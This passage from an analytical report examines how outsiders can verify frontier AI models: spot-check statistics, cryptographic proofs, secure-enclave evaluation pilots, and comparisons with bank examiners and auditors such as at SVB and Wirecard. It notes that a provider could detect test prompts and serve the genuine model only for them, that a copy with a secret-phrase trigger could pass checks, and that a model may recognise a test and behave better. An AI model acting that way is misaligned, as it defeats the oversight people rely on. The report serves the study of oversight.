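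This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But it reveals some of the weights, and it is guaranteed to detect a substitute only if that model behaves substantially differently from the promised one. A copy with one small change, such as a response to a secret phrase, might pass.

### How many checks are enough

Nobody has to check every reply. Suppose a provider serves a different model on 1% of requests, and every check of such a request detects it. One random check then has a 99% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 300 independent checks all find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of catching the provider at least once is about 95%. That figure falls quickly if the assumptions fail:

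| Assumption | Chance that 300 checks catch the provider |
|---|---|
| Every check of a substituted request detects it | 95% |
| Only half of such checks detect it | 78% |
| The provider recognises 90% of checks and uses the genuine model for them | 26% |
| The provider recognises all checks | 0% |

The calculation also assumes that the checks resemble real traffic. If a provider substitutes a model only for customers in one country, 300 checks from another country will find nothing. If rounding differences made 1% of honest replies fail the check, 300 checks would be just as likely to accuse an honest provider as to catch a dishonest one. Finally, the calculation assumes a verdict on each request. A proof or an attestation can give one, but the test that Miao and colleagues designed needs 250 requests to reach a single verdict.

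The most important assumption is that the provider can't tell checks from ordinary use. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with known test questions and answer any matches with the genuine model. One defence is to have the provider commit to its computation for every reply before it learns which replies will be checked. Liang and colleagues use the same order when testing a checkpoint, with the provider committing to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions. With live traffic, someone would also have to verify that the provider included every user's requests in the pool that checks are drawn from.

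### Proofs about training

A hash identifies the finished weights but doesn't show how the developer made them. An inspector might want proof that a company trained a model only on certain data, or that it did no further training after she examined a checkpoint. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could cover every step of training. Liang and colleagues report that an earlier system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes per step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and each step for a frontier model requires far more computation.

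Their own system has "proof of training" in its name, but it avoids this overhead by proving only what score a committed checkpoint gets on the auditor's data, not how the checkpoint was trained. An auditor could use it to confirm a safety result without seeing the weights, but not to find out which data or rewards produced the model. Other schemes have an auditor repeat the training, which would be hugely expensive for a frontier model. Even a complete proof of training would show only that the company used the data it had committed to, and someone would still have to find out what those data contained.

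### Pilots on private data and models

Some companies have let outsiders run code on material that the outsiders could not copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2023 project with the French video site Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote their code using invented data, then ran it on the site's real records of which videos it had shown, without seeing those records. The project came from the Christchurch Call, an alliance formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in New Zealand, and used software from OpenMined.

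OpenMined's 2024 trial with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic staff used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset in place of secret material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and doing the computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither side had yet protected anything confidential.

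Google DeepMind took that step with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, tested the model with unpublished questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. The setup hid the weights from both evaluators and their questions from Google.

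The pilot showed that two organisations can protect real secrets from each other in this way, but it gave outsiders little independent evidence about Google. Trask and colleagues admit in their technical report that nobody outside Google could inspect all of its code, and that AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues give no test scores and describe no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones serving Gemini's users. The evaluators sent prompts and judged the replies, so they learned nothing about the model's activations.

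The pilot's organisers found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Larger models will add technical problems because they have to run across many machines. The US standards agency NIST has also planned to work with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data and models.

### Verifying a model without understanding it

These methods check a model's identity and integrity, and a model can pass all of them without anyone understanding it. If a company openly deployed a network with one of the practically undetectable flaws that Goldwasser and colleagues described, the network's hash would match, the chip's signature would be valid and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm every reply, including those the flaw had corrupted.

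Verification does show which model a finding applies to. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. A changed hash could trigger that expiry. But rounding one weight changes the hash as completely as retraining the whole model, so someone would have to examine the new weights to find out what had changed.

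## How outsiders see a regulated firm's records, compared with a frontier model

Most people never see a bank's loan files or a closed model's weights. But US law has let government examiners inspect national banks since the 1860s, and later laws gave officials similar rights over stockbrokers, drug factories and companies that sell shares to the public. These firms show how much outsiders can learn when the law gives them access. Even so, examiners and auditors have sometimes missed very large problems, or noticed them and done too little.

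### Inspecting a bank, a broker or a drug factory

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. The law reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. They don't need to suspect anything first. If a company affiliated with the bank refuses to cooperate, the bank can lose its right to operate. Full on-site examinations usually take place every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC page *Examinations*.

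Some OCC examiners work full time at the largest banks, and the agency periodically moves the examiner in charge to another bank, partly to keep examiners objective (*Large Bank Supervision*, 2018). A team of international regulators wanted to move resident examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. AI companies have only just begun to let evaluators in, but the same concern about objectivity will arise if those evaluators stay for years.

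Stockbrokers have to create and keep records that officials can inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires them to keep messages about their business for at least three years. If they store these electronically, the system must either prevent changes or record them all. American state laws on frontier AI don't appear to include a similar duty to keep checkpoints or transcripts.

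A drug factory is closer to an AI company in one respect, because officials can test the product as well as read about it. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration can enter a factory at any reasonable time, take samples, and look at the records, processes and controls that bear on whether its prescription drugs are sound. If the owner delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats the drugs as adulterated. A small sample can easily miss a rare fault, just as a tester's prompts can miss a model's rare behaviour, so inspectors also have to find out how the factory makes the drugs.

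All these inspectors depend on records that the firm writes itself. Since late 2021, the SEC has fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion, largely because their staff discussed business in private messaging apps and the firms kept no copies. Firms can withhold some documents because they contain legal advice, and employees occasionally destroy others. The FDA's right of inspection also generally excludes financial data, pricing data and much research data.

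The public sees little of what examiners find. Only certain state auditors and those authorised by statute, the courts or Congress may inspect a national bank. The OCC may publish an examination report if a bank hasn't satisfactorily followed its recommendations within 120 days, but it must give the bank 90 days' notice. Examiners can therefore threaten a stubborn bank with publication, and a bank that cooperates can normally expect them to keep its problems secret.

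### Auditors and their inspectors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also have to publish annual accounts and hire an independent auditor to check them. The auditor tests a sample of the entries, often by asking someone outside the company. If the accounts show $10 million in a bank, for example, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance.

After auditors failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect them. A "deficiency" in its statistics means that, in the inspectors' view, an auditor approved something without enough evidence. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reported the latest figures, which cover parts of 780 audits:

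| Auditors inspected | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks, with up to 100 listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside them | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected for review in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

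These rates probably exaggerate how often ordinary audits are deficient, because inspectors choose most of the audits they inspect by risk, as Flook notes in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a defence from the auditors' industry body, mentions only one restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025. But shareholders pay auditors to find out whether the accounts are right, which an auditor can't do without evidence.

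Some people doubt that the improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. By the post's calculation, a fall as large as EY's, from 28% to 5% in one year, would happen by chance about once in 6,000 times. Either the auditors had improved a great deal or their inspectors had become more lenient. The post leans towards leniency but acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. The PCAOB's chairman said the board was still working out what had caused the results. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

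The PCAOB also keeps its criticism of an auditor's internal quality controls secret for a year, and publishes it only if the auditor doesn't fix the problems. In September 2026 it published such criticism from two older reports (PCAOB 2026). Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to supervise AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. That would make AI auditing more credible, but if the body worked in secret as the PCAOB does, the public would have to trust it much as they now trust the developers.

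Shareholders of a company incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are, may inspect its books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. Judges sometimes let them see emails too, but in March 2025 the state limited the right mainly to formal documents, such as board minutes, papers prepared for the board and three years of annual accounts. To get anything else, a shareholder usually has to show a compelling need and prove with strong evidence that the record is essential. Anthropic is also a Delaware corporation, but the listed documents don't include a model's weights.

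### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits mainly for technology companies and their investors. Its customers could withdraw their money at any time, but the bank had put much of it into bonds that would not pay out in full for years. This was dangerous if interest rates rose. Take a $100 bond that pays $1.50 a year for another ten years. If new bonds pay 4%, the old one is worth only what its future payments are worth at that rate:

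value = 1.50/1.04 + 1.50/1.04² + … + 101.50/1.04¹⁰ ≈ $80

Interest rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5% between March and December 2022. By the end of the year, the published accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value. The bank's entire capital was $15.5 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Accounting rules let the bank leave the loss on these bonds out of its capital as long as it didn't sell them. KPMG approved the accounts two weeks before the bank failed.

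The Federal Reserve was the bank's main federal supervisor. Its own review, published after the failure, contains a remarkable list of what examiners had noticed:

| Date | What examiners found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Repeated weaknesses in risk management | Rated the bank's management satisfactory |
| Examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022 | Weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk | Gave advice but made no formal finding |
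| November 2021 | Basic faults in its preparations for large withdrawals | Made six formal findings but kept a satisfactory or better rating |
| May 2022 | A risk-management programme that was "not effective" | Made three formal findings |
| August 2022 | Serious faults in governance | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Unreliable forecasts of the effect of interest rates | Made a formal finding and planned another downgrade |

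On 9 March 2023, the day after Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion. The next day they asked for another $100 billion, bringing the total to roughly 85% of all deposits, and Californian regulators closed the bank. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required it to fix some of the problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it. In May 2023, officials put the cost to the national deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

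Lack of access doesn't explain this, because the roughly 20 people who supervised the bank could ask for any record they wanted. The Federal Reserve blames a culture in which supervisors valued consensus and kept collecting evidence when they should have acted. The inspector general adds that supervisors of banks this size tended to focus on risk-management procedures and should have looked harder at the bonds. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that bank supervision in general had come to resemble management consulting. Examiners who spend their time on procedures can easily miss a loss that anyone could find by subtracting one published number from another.

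The bank's depositors could have done that subtraction, but they couldn't have known about the findings. Examiners' ratings are secret, and banks may not reveal their own. The public saw the evidence only when the Federal Reserve released its review, along with what Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* calls a trove of confidential supervisory material. Secrecy has a good justification here, since news of a bad rating might have started the run earlier. But more than 94% of the deposits were uninsured, so customers risked a great deal of money without being told about the bank's known problems.

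### What Wirecard's auditors accepted

Silicon Valley Bank's records were mostly accurate, but those of Wirecard, a German payments company, were not. Investors valued Wirecard at more than €20 billion when it joined Germany's main stock index in 2018. It reported large profits from partners who supposedly processed payments for it in Asia, and said much of the money from this business was in bank accounts managed by trustees.

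EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and approved every set of accounts up to 2018. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that, from 2016 to 2018, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money Wirecard claimed to have there. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate after press reports of fraud, said in April 2020 that it could not confirm about €1 billion in such bank accounts or establish that the revenue from Wirecard's Asian partners was real.

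Wirecard's accounts listed €1.9 billion as held at two banks in the Philippines. When its auditor, EY, finally sought reliable confirmation, both banks said the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts on 18 June 2020, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. EY called it an elaborate fraud involving several parties, which is true, but asking the bank is a standard defence against this kind of fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest firms.

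Journalists had got closer to the truth without any right of access to Wirecard's records. In 2019 *Financial Times* reporters visited the address of one of the company's supposed partners in the Philippines and found the home of a retired seaman. Germany's financial regulator responded to the newspaper's reporting by filing a criminal complaint against two of its journalists. The regulator had also temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares.

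The fraud collapsed because Wirecard could forge a bank's documents but couldn't control the bank's answer. Most of a firm's important records have a counterpart elsewhere, such as a customer's copy of a contract or a supplier's record of an invoice. Far fewer of the records for a frontier model do. Users have copies of their own conversations, and a cloud company may know how much computing a developer used, but usually nobody outside the developer has a copy of the model's training data, test results or weights. A signed statement from a secure chip is probably the nearest equivalent to a letter from the bank, because the developer doesn't make the chip.

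### The five questions for firms and models

The same five questions that help judge an outsider's view of a model can be asked about a regulated firm.

| Question | A large bank or listed company in the US | A closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the outsider sees? | Examiners for a bank's records, the law for published accounts, and the firm for most other material | Mostly the developer |
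| Can anyone compel access? | Yes, and examiners do so routinely | Courts and regulators can demand documents, and the European Commission can demand the weights but apparently hasn't |
| Can the outsider check that the material is genuine and complete? | Often, by asking banks, customers and suppliers | Software can identify the weights, but missing tests, logs and models are hard to detect |
| Can the outsider understand it? | Usually, with training in accounting or banking | The documents, yes, but only part of what the weights encode |
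| Who decides what the outsider may publish? | The law requires accounts, and regulators keep most findings secret | The developer often has a say in what evaluators publish |

The main advantage of a listed company for the public is that it has less freedom over what goes in its accounts than an AI developer has over what goes in a system card. Accounting rules fix the format, so investors can compare two banks, and executives can go to prison for certifying accounts they know to be false. Some states now require AI developers to publish safety information, but mostly let them decide what to measure. But any user can ask a model thousands of questions, and no customer can test a bank's lending decisions that way. The public therefore knows more about how a model behaves than about how a bank's staff behave, but less about whether the developer's reports are accurate than about whether the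 bank's are.

An independent researcher can study an American bank without its permission, though she has no right to enter it. Every American bank files a standard financial report each quarter, which anyone can download, and she can publish whatever she finds. She can run far better experiments on a closed model than on a bank, but only through an account the developer can close. If the developer publishes the weights, she can study the model in more detail than any outsider could study a bank. She still won't have an equivalent of the quarterly report, with standard figures on training data, failed tests and incidents.

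Contracted evaluators resemble auditors most closely. Both work for the company under a contract, depend on its cooperation and may hesitate to offend it. They differ mainly in what happens when they leave. A listed company must have an auditor. If the auditor resigns or is dismissed, an American company must tell the public within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements. Investors noticed at once when EY refused to sign Wirecard's accounts. By contrast, an AI developer could leave METR's joint exercise without anyone outside knowing. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI can at least report some refusals, but no law makes the company replace an evaluator who quits.

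A determined liar can fool auditors almost as easily as evaluators, as happened at Wirecard. But the PCAOB inspects the largest American audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, whereas nobody routinely inspects an AI evaluator's files.

In practice, the gap is widest for regulators. Bank examiners can read everything and have done so many times, while the Commission's power over models is a few months old. Examiners also have methods for drawing conclusions from records, and could calculate the loss on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds from the interest rate and the payment dates, as in the example above. Nobody has a formula that turns 2.8 trillion weights into a probability that a model will deceive its users. A regulator that obtained the weights would still need to run tests and might depend on the developer's staff to explain the results.

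An AI regulator could also repeat the Federal Reserve's mistake at Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners understood most of the individual problems and still waited to act. It would have more excuses for waiting, because the evidence from a model's internals is more ambiguous and the companies may be politically powerful. The examiners' experience suggests that deadlines for acting on findings matter as much as the right to make them.

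Among outsiders, courts treat banks and AI developers most alike. A judge can order either to hand over emails and logs, and lawyers can question its employees under oath. Courts may not see a bank's examination reports, however, because supervisors can often claim a legal privilege over them. In a dispute over an AI system, the court might also want someone to rerun the model, which would require the developer to have kept the input and the right checkpoint.

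### What a model allows that a firm doesn't

Nobody can rerun Silicon Valley Bank's history to see what its managers would have done if examiners had made a formal finding about interest rates in 2020. They might have bought fewer long-term bonds, or they might have ignored the finding, as they did many other warnings. Investigators can interview the managers, but memories change, and those who might face a lawsuit have reasons to remember selectively.

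With a model, an examiner can test the alternative by restoring the checkpoint and changing one sentence of the prompt. She can also copy the model so that ten teams can study it at once without affecting each other's results. In that sense a model is a much better subject for investigation than a firm, whose employees would notice the first team and prepare for the second.

Banks run imaginary crises, called stress tests, but they calculate the results with models of the bank that their own staff have built. When Silicon Valley Bank failed its internal tests in 2022, its managers arranged some extra funding but also switched to less conservative assumptions. In April, when the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk, they had changed their assumption about how long customers would leave money in their accounts and removed some of the bank's protection against rising rates. A test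 of an AI model runs the model itself, so the developer can't improve the result merely by changing a forecast of what the model would do.

Two things reduce this advantage. A model may recognise the test and behave better than usual, as bank staff may when an examiner is in the building. Unlike bank staff, it can't remember the examiner or discuss the test afterwards if she restores the original checkpoint. More importantly, a closed model's developer decides who can run the experiment.

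### Whether a bank is a fair comparison

Banks have had much longer than AI developers to get used to inspection. The OCC says the National Bank Act of the 1860s authorised it to hire examiners, whereas the first general-purpose chatbots reached the public in 2022. On this view, it is unfair to blame AI developers for lacking institutions that other industries took generations and several disasters to build.

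The industry's youth explains much of the gap, but a person who relies on a model today still depends on its developer's account of it. The objection is more useful as a prediction that outsiders' access will improve. The new European powers and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are evidence that it already has. But banking shows that progress can reverse. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 a year earlier, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

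When the OCC hired its first examiners, they could read a ledger because double-entry bookkeeping was already centuries old. AI regulators are getting their powers before anyone can fully read a model. The product they oversee also changes faster. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so an inspector who came every 12 to 18 months, as bank examiners do, could miss several models.

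Another objection is that most companies aren't regulated like banks. A privately owned American manufacturer doesn't usually have to publish accounts, and no examiner works in its offices. Compared with such a firm, the leading AI developers are fairly open. They publish long reports on their products, let some outsiders in and sell public access to the model. This is a good defence against the charge that AI developers are unusually secretive for private companies.

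Governments examine banks closely because a bank's failure hurts people who had no part in its decisions. Silicon Valley Bank's failure, for example, cost the federal deposit insurance fund billions. Frontier developers warn that their models could help criminals attack important software or cause serious harm by acting on their own. If they are right, a frontier developer is more like a bank or a drug company than an ordinary firm such as a furniture maker. If the dangers are small, the expense of bank-style examination would be hard to justify.

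The best objection is that an AI developer is also an ordinary firm, with emails, contracts, minutes and accounts that the authorities can subpoena, as the FTC has done. Outsiders can therefore learn everything about a developer that they could learn about any similar company, and they can study the model as well, so they seem to be better off.

An AI developer's records contain less of what outsiders need to know than a bank's records do. A bank's loan is a legal agreement, so an examiner who reads the agreement and the payment history knows most of what there is to know about the loan. An AI developer's documents describe its model only as far as its staff have understood it. If they never tested for a certain kind of deception, a subpoena for every document in the building won't reveal it. Someone has to examine the model itself, and in most cases that still requires the developer's permission.

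A subpoena also covers less than an examination, and it usually comes only after someone suspects a problem. A bank examiner can open a file out of curiosity and follow up on whatever she finds.
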